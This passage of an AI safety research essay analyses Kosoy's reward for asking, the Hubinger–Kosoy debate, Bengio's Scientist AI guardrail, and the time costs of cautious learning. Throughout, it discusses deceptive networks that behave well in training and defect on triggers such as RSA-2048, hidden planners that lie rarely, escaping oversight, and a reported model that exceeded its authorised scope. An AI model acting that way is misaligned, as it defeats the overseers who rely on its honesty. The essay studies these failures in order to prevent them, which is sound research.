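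This partly answers Hubinger's complaint that local search returns only the model that is easiest to find, since the sampler is trained to match the posterior. But the training still uses gradient descent, and if the sampler never generates a certain kind of hypothesis during training, nothing corrects the probability it gives to hypotheses of that kind.

Finding a rare hypothesis by sampling also takes many samples. The learner needs about 3/w samples to have a 95 percent chance of drawing a hypothesis of posterior weight w at least once. That is about 27 samples to draw either of the two amount rules, which have a combined weight of 1/9, and about three million to draw a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million.

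A very large ensemble is the obvious alternative. If the prior is over neural networks, a large enough ensemble should behave much like an exact posterior. But that ensemble could have to be enormous, and a method aimed directly at the posterior might get close with far fewer resources. Guarantees may also be easier to prove for such a method. A developer might be able to read and edit the prior, and could ask what would follow from a very unlikely event, such as somebody carrying out a particular complicated plan. In an ensemble of 100 networks, perhaps none would give a sensible answer to that question.

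Sceptics reply that an ensemble of capable models would already provide most of the benefit. They accept that readable theories would be very useful, but say that the hard part is making capable models readable, and that Bayesian methods don't obviously help with that. The advantages of an explicit posterior remain speculative until somebody builds a system that uses one at scale.

### Rewarding a network for asking

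Kosoy suggested training the decision to ask directly. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she proposed training a predictor on synthetic worlds drawn from a reasonable prior, such as short programs with limited computing time or neural networks with random weights. For each decision, the predictor either asks, for a reward of 0, or makes a prediction, for a reward of

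1 − (1 − δ) × max over outcomes i of (pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome i and qᵢ is the true one, which the developer can look up because the world is simulated. The parameters δ and ε are small positive numbers, unrelated to the δ and ε in Kosoy's query bound. With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, the rewards for a decision with two outcomes are:

| Predicted probability of one outcome | True probability | Reward |
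|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −44.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −89.9 |

The rule is strict. In the second row, overestimating an outcome by about a tenth removes nearly all of the reward. The formula counts only overestimates, as in Cohen and colleagues' safety argument, but underestimating one outcome means overestimating another.

This reward distinguishes the two cases that the average could not. If the clerk approves half of all such invoices at random, predicting 0.5 gives a reward of 0.1. If she is certain to approve or certain to refuse, but the network hasn't learned which, predicting 0.5 gives a reward of −44.9, so querying is better.

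The parameters play a role similar to that of α. With these values, a confident prediction is worth making only if its chance of being completely wrong is below about one in 900. To make the network ask when that chance is one in a million, the developer would have to shrink ε about 1,000-fold. The worst penalty would then be around 100,000, but it would occur so rarely in training that gradient descent might learn little from it. Kosoy said that the proposal was "probably not quite right", but that something in that general direction might work.

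### Whether the network would pursue the reward

Hubinger objected that training a network on a reward doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue it. A single network also lacks the constraint that limits Cohen and colleagues' imitator to actions the true model allows.

Kosoy answered that a network that isn't pursuing the reward will fall short in the synthetic worlds, and that developers can measure this because they know the best possible score there and the score for always asking. Hubinger said this test fails for a deceptive network, which would score well in training so it could misbehave later, and he raised the RSA-2048 trigger.

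Kosoy thought it unnecessary to find every exponentially rare failure. The developer can test the system in n synthetic worlds, running it in each for as long as it will run in deployment, which brings the chance of failure down to roughly 1/n. By the statistical rule of three, three million runs without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. For a system meant to run for a year, that is three million simulated years. Kosoy called this amount of computation prohibitive, but not exponentially so.

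Hubinger accepted that this might deal with a network that fails at random, but he was worried about one that fails only when it detects that training is over. Kosoy asked how the network could detect this, since it is trained on one random universe after another, and under the realizability assumption the real world is another draw from the same prior. Hubinger replied that practical machine learning never looks like that. He said the network would learn from internet text what year it is, whether anybody has factored RSA-2048 and how closely people are monitoring it.

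But Kosoy's proposal uses no internet text. It would train only on synthetic data unconnected to the real world, so the disagreement turned to whether such a system could compete. She argued that it could. If a powerful predictor makes a false prediction on purpose, it must contain the knowledge that the prediction is false, and another algorithm could use that knowledge to decide when to ask. This second algorithm does not depend on the details of the physical world, so a training method powerful enough to produce the predictor should be able to find the second algorithm using synthetic data alone.

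Hubinger thought the second algorithm would be much harder to find. The deceptive network might amount to "think up good strategies for achieving X" and work out its deception only when it runs, so its weights would contain no ready-made component for judging its own honesty. Kosoy replied that the same network could think up good strategies for earning her reward instead. Hubinger expected any goal that people would be happy with to be far more complex than an arbitrary X. Kosoy pointed out that her reward isn't complex, and it can be written in one line. But a short goal isn't necessarily easy for gradient descent to find, and neither of them had an experiment to settle this.

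Hubinger then used the earlier comparison of two planners, in which the treacherous one has the shorter goal. Kosoy said that the comparison explains why a network might misbehave when conditions change, but that conditions don't change in her proposal. Hubinger called this a fair objection, but thought it would probably be impossible to stop any competitive system from telling training and deployment apart. Kosoy said that in that case the weak point is realizability, which Cohen and colleagues also assume, and not the difference between deep learning and Bayesian reasoning. Hubinger agreed, given her definition of realizability, and seriously questioned whether the assumption applies in practice.

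Kosoy's test measures an average over the prior, so realizability alone isn't enough. If the average failure rate is 1/n, the rate in a world with prior weight w could be as high as 1/(n × w). If the average is one in a million and the real world's prior weight is one in a billion, this bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the failure rate. Her test, like Cohen and colleagues' choice of α, therefore depends on how much weight the prior gives to the truth.

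TabPFN is the best evidence for Kosoy's side of the argument about competitiveness. It was trained only on synthetic tables, yet it outperformed methods trained on real ones. But one variant, Real-TabPFN, continues training on real tables, which is the kind of step Hubinger expected competitive developers to take. He thought fine-tuning on real data would far outweigh anything the synthetic training had achieved.

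The case for using real data is stronger for language. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that language models learn from books, code and conversations written by people, which match the tasks people want done, whereas random programs may give such tasks very little probability. They suggest mixing the two kinds of data, but the real text would contain the clues that worried Hubinger. A developer who leaves out real text needs a synthetic prior rich enough to produce something like an ordinary email. Otherwise, the first real email the network receives will be enough to distinguish deployment from training.

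## Scientist AI as a full-scale candidate

Scientist AI is a plan to train a very large network to stand in for many hypotheses. Bengio would train it on much the same text as an ordinary language model, with labels that separate what people have said from established facts, whereas Kosoy would leave real text out of training. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, plans to build the guardrail first and an agent later.

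Bengio described the plan in a spring 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours and promised a paper with the mathematics. He and his colleagues released it in July as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The paper sets requirements for each component and argues for what follows from them, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm for labelling the text.

### From labelled text to an agent

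The design has five steps:

1. Label the data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a certain source said something at a certain time.
2. Propose explanations. A component called the Explainer writes statements in ordinary language that might account for the records. Nobody has observed whether these statements are true, so statisticians call them latent variables.
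3. Estimate probabilities. A network called the Predictor takes a statement and its context, and outputs the probability that the statement is true. Training pulls these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior.
4. Check for harm. A guardrail asks the same Predictor how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the risk is too high.
5. Choose actions. In the planned agent, the same network also estimates which actions would achieve the user's goal safely.

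Suppose a company gets an email announcing that a supplier's bank account has changed. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word of such text, so it learns what a typical clerk would reply. Scientist AI records only that somebody sent the email, with details such as the sender and date. The Explainer must include the email's claim among its latent statements, so it proposes "the supplier's account has changed", perhaps with "a thief wrote the email".

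Suppose that before the email arrived there was a 1 percent chance that the supplier was changing accounts and a 0.5 percent chance that a thief was about to impersonate it, and that either would certainly produce this email. The posterior probabilities are then two-thirds for a real change and one-third for theft. If the sender's address is also a day old, which is true of one in 1,000 genuine emails but half of fraudulent ones, the probability of theft rises to 99.6 percent.

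The Predictor can answer in a single pass, or it can average its answers over several sets of statements from the Explainer. Averaging is slower and resembles the written reasoning of current chatbots, except that the Predictor assigns a probability to every statement in the argument, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

Wiblin asked whether the system could learn without any verified facts. Bengio said it couldn't, because the network needs them to learn how a factual statement differs from a quotation. The subject of the facts hardly matters. He expects the network to apply the distinction it learns in mathematics and programming to psychology and politics, where nearly all the data are communication acts.

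The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, p₁, with the probability if it withholds the answer, p₀. It calculates

increase in risk = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

and counts any negative result as zero. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 percent chance of working, and the guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm was 1 percent anyway, releasing the figure multiplies the odds by 42, an increase of about 3.7 on this scale.

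On this scale, a tiny increase in risk can count for more than a large one. Going from one in a billion to one in a million multiplies the odds by 1,000, while going from 50 to 60 percent multiplies them by only 1.5. A guardrail that let the odds no more than double would block the first increase and allow the second. Bengio and colleagues set a floor and treat every probability below it as equal to the floor. The developer has to set the floor low enough to register rare disasters but high enough to avoid constant false alarms.

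A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a candidate has a 90 percent chance of winning if the published forecast favours her and a 20 percent chance otherwise. Either number would be accurate once published, so choosing between them could decide the election. The design leaves that choice to separate code, which must follow explicit, auditable rules, such as choosing the forecast with less predicted harm.

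To build an agent, Bengio would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A separately trained agent might find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. He would therefore train the agent and guardrail together in one network, and avoid optimising the agent where the guardrail's estimates are unreliable. The network would also output a confidence interval, so the guardrail could reject a question when its estimate was too uncertain.

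### How the plan changed

Bengio's 2023 essay proposed a system that would only build theories and answer questions, leaving people to act on the answers. The February 2025 paper split this work between a model that generates theories and one that uses them to answer questions, and it proposed using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. Both presented the system as an alternative to agents.

LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical white paper from early 2026, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances (the ability to affect the world). The design aims for high intelligence with limited goals and affordances. Bengio told Wiblin that his earlier presentations had focused too much on systems that don't act, and that he had turned to agents more recently. Some critics had objected that anyone could easily turn such a predictor into an agent. Bengio now intends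 to do this himself while keeping the safety guarantee.

The safety argument is different too. In 2023, Bengio relied on networks converging on the correct posterior as they grow and train for longer. The 2026 theorem also covers networks that haven't converged, which will include every real network.

Bengio's 2024 harm bound used the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis, while the current guardrail uses the posterior average. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts that an action will certainly cause disaster but has only 0.1 percent of the weight, and all the others predict no harm. The average risk is then 0.1 percent, and the guardrail might allow the action.

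### Training without regard to consequences

The most important requirement is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who forecasts that his own team will lose and then throws the match to be proved right. A network trained only on a fixed set of past records gains nothing by making its own forecasts come true.

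Formally, the requirement is a symmetry condition. If relabelling possible futures leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must work the same way after the relabelling. Swapping heads and tails for future coin tosses can be one such relabelling. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, and argue that an objective that favoured certain futures would break it.

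In their example, a counter starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time. The published forecast sets the chance of moving up, within limits of 25 and 75 percent, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor with the symmetry can't steer the counter towards +10 from every position, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −10 from the mirror-image positions. However, it could hold the counter near zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry therefore protects against some hidden goals but not others.

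Real networks will also break the symmetry because their errors are uneven, so the requirement applies to the training process and not to each network it produces. Testing a finished network's answers can't easily show that its training met the requirement.

### The theorem

The main theorem concerns dangerous Predictors. The developer first specifies a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would increase the risk of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The increase is measured on the same scale as the guardrail, using probabilities from the exact posterior.

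The theorem groups Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. It then gives the bound

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. C is the most that training can multiply this fraction within a band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

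The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows from the assumption about C. That assumption requires only that C be finite, but the bound in this example would be useless if C were a trillion. Nobody can calculate C directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. As an illustration, they suppose that a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and that harming 100 users would take 100 wrong approvals for each of them. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence.

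A treacherous network's errors would not be independent, since one internal planner could produce all 10,000. If one network in a million at that level of loss contained such a planner, and the planner succeeded, R would be at least one in a million. The question is then how many of the networks that predict well are treacherous. Hubinger raised the same question about gradient descent.

Bengio makes the protection sound stronger than this in his summary for 80,000 Hours, where he says it covers anything a randomly initialised network could achieve only by incredible luck. But the theorem compares a trained network with random networks that happen to have the same loss. At a leading model's loss, such networks would be extraordinarily rare and very capable, so we can infer little about them from typical random networks, which can't do anything.

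Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner must either reveal itself in explanations that people can audit or make many wrong predictions, which would raise its loss. The second possibility offers little protection if the planner lies only rarely, because its average loss would barely change, as in Li and Teng's rare worlds.

Researchers could in principle show that R is too large by training many Predictors and searching each narrow band for dangerous ones. Finding none would prove much less, because by the rule of three, even 3,000 clean training runs with perfect tests would only show that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

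### What else has to hold

The safety argument also requires that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be good enough. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, because small risks can add up. Suppose each of 1,000 approved answers adds 0.01 to the risk on the guardrail's logarithmic scale. If these increases simply add together, they total 10, which would turn a one-in-a-million risk into about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment but leave its design to future work.

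The posterior itself could be misleading. Christiano feared that treacherous hypotheses might far outweigh the true one under a prior that favours short descriptions. If he is right, the posterior average could underestimate harm even in a perfectly trained network, and the theorem wouldn't reveal the problem because it measures danger with the same posterior. Bengio and colleagues expect harmful mechanisms to occupy a small part of the space of causal models under a broad prior, but this is an intuition, much like Kosoy's optimism about the ratio of treacherous to honest hypotheses.

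The case for accuracy assumes realizability, data that reveal enough about the world, and a network that comes close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask. Given the last assumption, Bengio and colleagues prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For instance, the share of questions on which the network gives a probability above 99 percent while the posterior is below 98 percent shrinks towards zero. Exceptions can remain at any stage of training, and a guardrail's worst mistake might be one of them.

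Even an accurate network may have learned things it doesn't express. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a network to report what it has learned instead of what a person would say. Labels help because people can ask about facts in the language the Explainer uses, but they don't help with knowledge the network can't put into words.

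The theorem covers a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of several interacting Predictors to later work, and they exclude agents built on top of a Predictor. Bengio said in the interview that similar mathematics would protect the agent, but the July paper doesn't prove it. The agent is therefore the version most likely to compete with leading models, but it has the least published support for its safety.

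### What it would cost

| Version | Claimed cost | Status of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors | About twice the computation of the agent alone | Applies to the Predictor if its training starts from scratch and meets the conditions |
| Existing model, fine-tuned | Much less than training from scratch | Lost |
| Full agent | About the same computation and size as a leading model | Claimed by Bengio, not covered by the July paper |

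The estimate of double the computation came from Wiblin, who reasoned that a developer would have to build two equally capable models. Bengio called it "roughly right". The other estimates in the table are Bengio's. He doesn't expect training to cost significantly more than it does now, because the design can use the same training techniques and kinds of network. He also said that LawZero couldn't afford a full agent, so companies, governments or philanthropists would have to pay for it.

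He told Wiblin that a guardrail needs less computation than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark in TRT World that it must be at least as smart as the agent, or with his warning later in the interview that an agent could find loopholes in a less capable monitor. A small guardrail might still stop careless or moderately capable agents.

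Wiblin's estimate counts the models to build but leaves out the computation needed for each decision. Suppose the Predictor averages over 20 sets of five latent statements. For each set, it has to evaluate the five statements and then the original question, so one estimate takes 120 calls. The guardrail needs two estimates, one for acting and one for abstaining, so a check could take 240 calls, before counting the Explainer's work. With a single pass per estimate, it would take two. A developer could reserve the slower method for risky actions, but would need a reliable way to recognise them.

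Labelling the data should take little computation by comparison. As a rule of thumb, training on a word takes about three times as much computation as reading it. If a labelling model a tenth the size of the model being trained read the whole dataset and rewrote it with labels, that would add about 7 percent to the computation for one training run. The developer could then reuse the labelled data.

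Starting from scratch is a bigger obstacle, because a company that builds on its existing models loses the guarantee. Fine-tuning one of them would be a cheap way to begin, and Bengio thinks it would probably be safe enough in practice, but the resulting guardrail might share the original model's blind spots. Wiblin noted that Anthropic appeared to be using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself, and he saw an advantage in a judge that was built differently, even if it was less intelligent. Goel and colleagues' findings on similar models support him, and suggest that fine-tuning would sacrifice some of the guardrail's independence as well as the guarantee.

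Consequence invariance also rules out some ordinary product development. A company couldn't show customers two versions of the Predictor and keep the one they preferred, because that would select a Predictor by the effects of its answers. The company could record what happened after release and add those records to the data for a later training run, as long as that run rewarded only accurate explanations of them.

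Finally, caution has a drawback whenever the system declines to act. If the guardrail in the staffing example passed 1 percent of actions to staff, the company would need 1,500 people on duty at any moment. If it abandoned those actions instead, the company would save the wages, but that work would be left undone. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and say that cases where inaction is risky need separate analysis.

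### Whether it would be as capable

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model with the same data and computation, for two reasons. First, its explanations have to support its predictions, somewhat as the steps of a proof support a theorem, whereas a current model can write a plausible argument that has little to do with its answer. Second, causes tend to stay the same when circumstances change, so a network that has learned why thieves impersonate suppliers should recognise the trick in a new format. A network that has learned the wording of old frauds may miss it.

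These are reasonable hopes, but they depend on training finding the right causes. Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume, rather than prove, that facts will play a central role in the best explanations and that the network will understand factual statements as people intend them. They also argue that the design keeps all of a language model's predictive power in principle, because one could ask how likely each possible word is to come next in any unfinished text. But asking about 100,000 possible words separately would take 100,000 queries, while an ordinary language model gives all those probabilities in one pass. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether current training methods would preserve this predictive power.

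Wiblin worried that the network might learn science well and psychology badly. Bengio answered that it would then give uncertain probabilities instead of confident false ones. That is a good way for a guardrail to fail, but the system would still be less capable. For example, a customer who wants help with a negotiation would get little from a system that keeps giving probabilities of about 50 percent.

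Wiblin also raised an older objection, that a system that only predicts will fall behind one that can run experiments. Bengio replied that a good predictor can estimate an experiment's information gain, meaning how much the result should reduce uncertainty between theories. In the earlier example, the supplier rule has a weight of 8/9 and the amount rule 1/9, so the uncertainty between them is 0.50 bits. Asking the clerk about an $80,000 invoice from a listed supplier would remove 0.45 bits on average. Asking about a $3,000 invoice from the same supplier would remove none, because both rules predict approval.

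An agent could use these estimates to choose experiments, and the guardrail would block any that might hurt people. This answers the objection in principle, since nothing in the design prevents a predictor from recommending experiments. But carrying them out takes an agent, and in the current design the network must be retrained before the results become part of its lasting knowledge. Bengio expects to borrow whatever methods other researchers find for updating models continually. The system would also choose some of its successor's training data, but the July paper requires that nobody select the data to steer the outcome.

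Practical skill is a harder test. Wiblin pointed out that earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to become useful agents. Bengio would train Scientist AI on records of what any agent did and what happened next, without reinforcement learning. Many such records already exist, but they cover situations that other agents got into, and Scientist AI will make different mistakes, which may lead to situations the records don't cover. Sekhari and colleagues' work on imitation shows how serious this problem can be, since learning some tasks from noisy recordings takes exponentially many examples.

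Wiblin asked why companies hadn't invested in the approach if it would give them better models. Bengio said that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. He thought attention was scarcer than money. Wiblin added that a leading company that moved 20 percent of its staff to the project would fall behind if the project failed, while a company already losing might welcome the gamble. Bengio found this plausible but preferred to have a coalition of governments sponsor the project.

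His explanation is credible for the period before July 2026, when outsiders couldn't examine the full argument. It will become less convincing if companies study the paper and still decline to run even small, inexpensive trials.

### What has been measured

LawZero plans to test its approach on models much smaller than the leading ones. In one test Bengio described, researchers would train a model with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, then compare its honesty and ability with those of an open model of the same size trained on the same data. In another, they would fine-tune a larger existing model, preferably one that has not yet undergone reinforcement learning, using the new objective and labelled data. They would track whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues, and whether ability also falls.

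The one measured result Bengio gave in the interview complicates the second test. LawZero found that even a little fine-tuning, on any data, lowered the benchmark scores of most open models. Bengio concluded that the developers had probably fitted their models too closely to the benchmarks. He may be right, but fine-tuning can also make a network lose real skills. Researchers could isolate the effect of Scientist AI's objective by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same text in the ordinary way. If both copies' scores fell by the same amount, the new objective wouldn't be the cause.

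The like-for-like comparison was still only planned at the time of the interview, and the July paper offers mathematics and informal arguments but no test scores. The best measured evidence for training a network to approximate a posterior is therefore still TabPFN's success on small tables, which did not involve labelled text, an Explainer or a guardrail.

Bengio thought that a proof of concept would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions. LawZero (2026) has since announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which by his estimate is enough for the proof of concept. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

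## What a developer would give up

Even if LawZero's first products work in 2027, companies will have to decide whether a cautious learner is worth what they would lose by using it. Extra computation would put a developer behind its rivals for a while, and a developer that relied on imitation might never catch up.

### The ceiling on imitation

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* objected that an imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator. On any single decision, Cohen and colleagues' imitator is at most twice as likely as the demonstrator to take a given action, whether the action is brilliant or disastrous. If a chess player finds the winning move in some position one time in 1,000, her imitator will find it at most one time in 500, and closer to one in 1,000 once it rarely queries her. It will also make her ordinary mistakes about as often as she does.

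Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A chess program that plays millions of games against itself, with a reward for each win, can learn moves that no person would have shown it. Developers train leading language models in a similar way on programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer.

The ceiling applies to imitation, not to every cautious learner. Cohen said in the discussion that he had used a similar approach to make predictions for an agent that plans to earn rewards. He saw no way for an ideal planner to introduce hidden goals of its own, because it picks whatever plan the predictions favour. But he and his co-authors hadn't proved finite error bounds for that agent, though they had for the imitator.

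Bengio wants to do without reinforcement learning because he thinks rewarding a system for results in the world can give it goals that nobody chose. He told 80,000 Hours that he once showed a group of specialists in it a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." Scientist AI wouldn't have to copy people, so it could in principle recommend an action that nobody has ever taken.

### Combining many imitators

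An imitator can be much faster than its demonstrator, and a developer can run many copies. If a copy of the clerk needs one second for a job that takes her five minutes, 1,000 copies work as fast as 300,000 clerks. Iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal of Christiano's, tries to turn this speed into greater ability:

1. Train an imitator of a person.
2. Let the person solve harder problems by dividing them among many copies of the imitator.
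3. Train a new imitator to do directly what the person and the copies did together.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new imitator.

Suppose the clerk can recognise a forged invoice but could never trace a fraud that involves 10,000 suppliers. A team of 10,000 copies of her, each checking one supplier, with a few more comparing the reports, might manage it. The next imitator would learn to trace such frauds without the team. This only works if the problem splits into parts that a person could do. Ten thousand mediocre chess players voting on each move, for example, would probably still lose to a grandmaster.

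The commenter who pointed out the ceiling had anticipated this reply and worried that errors would accumulate. Each new imitator copies a system that already contains the previous imitator's errors, so a small drift in each round could become a large one. Kosoy didn't consider this fatal. She argued that adding rounds is much like imitating for longer, so the developer can choose a more cautious α, with a bounded downside. Cohen thought that the bounds for successive rounds should chain together but "would definitely grow".

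In each round, the chance that the true model ever drops out of the top set is at most α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. Over ten rounds, the chance is at most ten times that if w stays the same. The developer can compensate by making α ten times smaller, but this makes the limit on queries about ten times larger in each round. The limit for all ten rounds is then about 100 times the original limit for one round.

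The bound on bad events compounds with each round of imitation. The crude doubling argument shows that the first imitator's risk over 1,000 decisions is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the demonstrator's. The second imitator learns from a system that contains the first, so its limit is 2²⁰⁰⁰ times the original demonstrator's risk, and after ten rounds the limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times. The real increase may be far smaller, but nobody has proved that it is.

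Large teams raise a similar problem within a single round. Suppose each of 1,000 copies is 1 percent more likely than the person to do its part in some harmful plan. The probability that all of them do it could then be about 21,000 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰) times as high as for 1,000 people. If the excess is only 0.1 percent, the factor is 2.7. Christiano therefore thought a team of N copies might need an excess of no more than 1/N. By his earlier estimate, the number of queries would then grow at least in proportion to N. He wondered whether a cleverer predictor could avoid this. Cohen doubted that a looser limit would be enough.

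Realizability also becomes harder to defend, because after enough rounds the team is too complex for the next imitator to model exactly. Kosoy hoped to handle this with infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning for when no hypothesis describes the world completely. Another commenter accepted that the guarantees could carry over from round to round but still expected the plan to fail, because people themselves "have bad safety properties". Christiano also thought an ideal version of such a team would probably not be aligned with what people want.

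### From overhead to delay

A developer that needs F times as much computation as its rival can match the rival's present system once its own computation has grown F-fold. If both have the same budget and their computation grows g-fold each year, then

delay in years = ln F / ln g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. The table uses overhead factors of 2 (Wiblin's estimate for a guardrail), 10 (for an ensemble of ten) and 100 (from Demski's example of 100 hypotheses).

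| Growth per year | Assumption | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Training computation grows as it has since 2020 | 5 months | 17 months | 2.9 years |
| 15× | Algorithms also become 3× as efficient each year | 3 months | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 3.6× | Training runs stop getting longer | 6.5 months | 22 months | 3.6 years |
| 2.5× | Growth falls to the rate for new AI chips | 9 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |

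The second row assumes that the cautious learner benefits from better algorithms as much as its rival does. That is plausible for Scientist AI, which would use ordinary networks and training techniques, but less plausible for a learner built on specialised methods.

The last two rows may soon become more realistic. Training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, although developers could respond by using more chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than that and may hold a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world produces. Slower growth lengthens the delay, but rivals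 also improve less during each month of it.

The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the five-month lag from a factor of 2 would leave a developer about six points behind, roughly what models without built-in reasoning gain in a year.

For the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ that Christiano feared, the formula gives 43 years, or 26 with better algorithms. Neither figure is meaningful, because growth can't continue for that long. Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and 43 years at that rate would make a training run more than 10²³ times as expensive as it is today. Christiano was worried about the computation for each decision, though, rather than for training. If an ordinary decision takes 10¹⁴ operations, the largest known AI data centre, which is equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, would need almost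 three quadrillion years to make one that took 2¹⁰⁰ times as many.

Smaller costs per decision also last longer than the table suggests. A customer who won't pay more per answer has to wait for computation to get cheaper, and the performance a dollar buys is rising by only 49 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold overhead takes almost six years to disappear, or about 18 months if algorithms also become three times as efficient each year. Better chips don't reduce the wages of the people who answer queries.

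### The delays companies have accepted

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some time for safety in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope.

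Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. At fivefold annual growth, one year would cover an overhead factor of 5 and two years a factor of 25. Two years would therefore be enough for an ensemble of ten, but not for 100 hypotheses.

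This record gives good reason to think that developers could accept a method that needs more computation. The companies accepted these delays during intense competition, and OpenAI held back a model that it had already paid to train. A safer method might also prevent some of the pauses. If it prevented one eight-week pause, a company would lose no time overall even if the method needed 28 percent more computation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

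The case against is stronger for large overheads. A two-week pause causes as much delay as an overhead factor of 1.06, and a six-week pause as much as a factor of 1.2. Both factors are small compared with 2, let alone 10. A pause also ends, while a developer with a permanent overhead stays behind for as long as its rivals avoid that overhead. And the companies were reacting to dangerous behaviour they had already seen, so we can't infer from their pauses whether they would accept a longer delay to prevent dangers that are still theoretical.

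Shelving a release is even weaker evidence, because a company can keep using the model internally and continue its research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. Musk suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would give safety researchers some time, but it wouldn't show that anyone was willing to use a more expensive training method.

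Amodei's year or two also depends on other developers slowing down. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and then an attempt at an agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed with the need to pace the frontier. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that it doesn't always do so and is still racing towards superintelligence.

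The delay matters for safety too. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be powerful enough to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, a cautious learner that reaches the same ability 17 months after its rivals would arrive too late to prevent the first such attacks.

### Guardrail, fine-tuning or replacement

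A developer gives up the least by adding a guardrail, because it can keep its existing models and training methods. If the guardrail costs a tenth as much to train as the agent and the money comes from the same budget, the developer is delayed by about three weeks. Companies accepted delays at least that long in 2026. A guardrail as capable as the agent would delay the developer by about five months.

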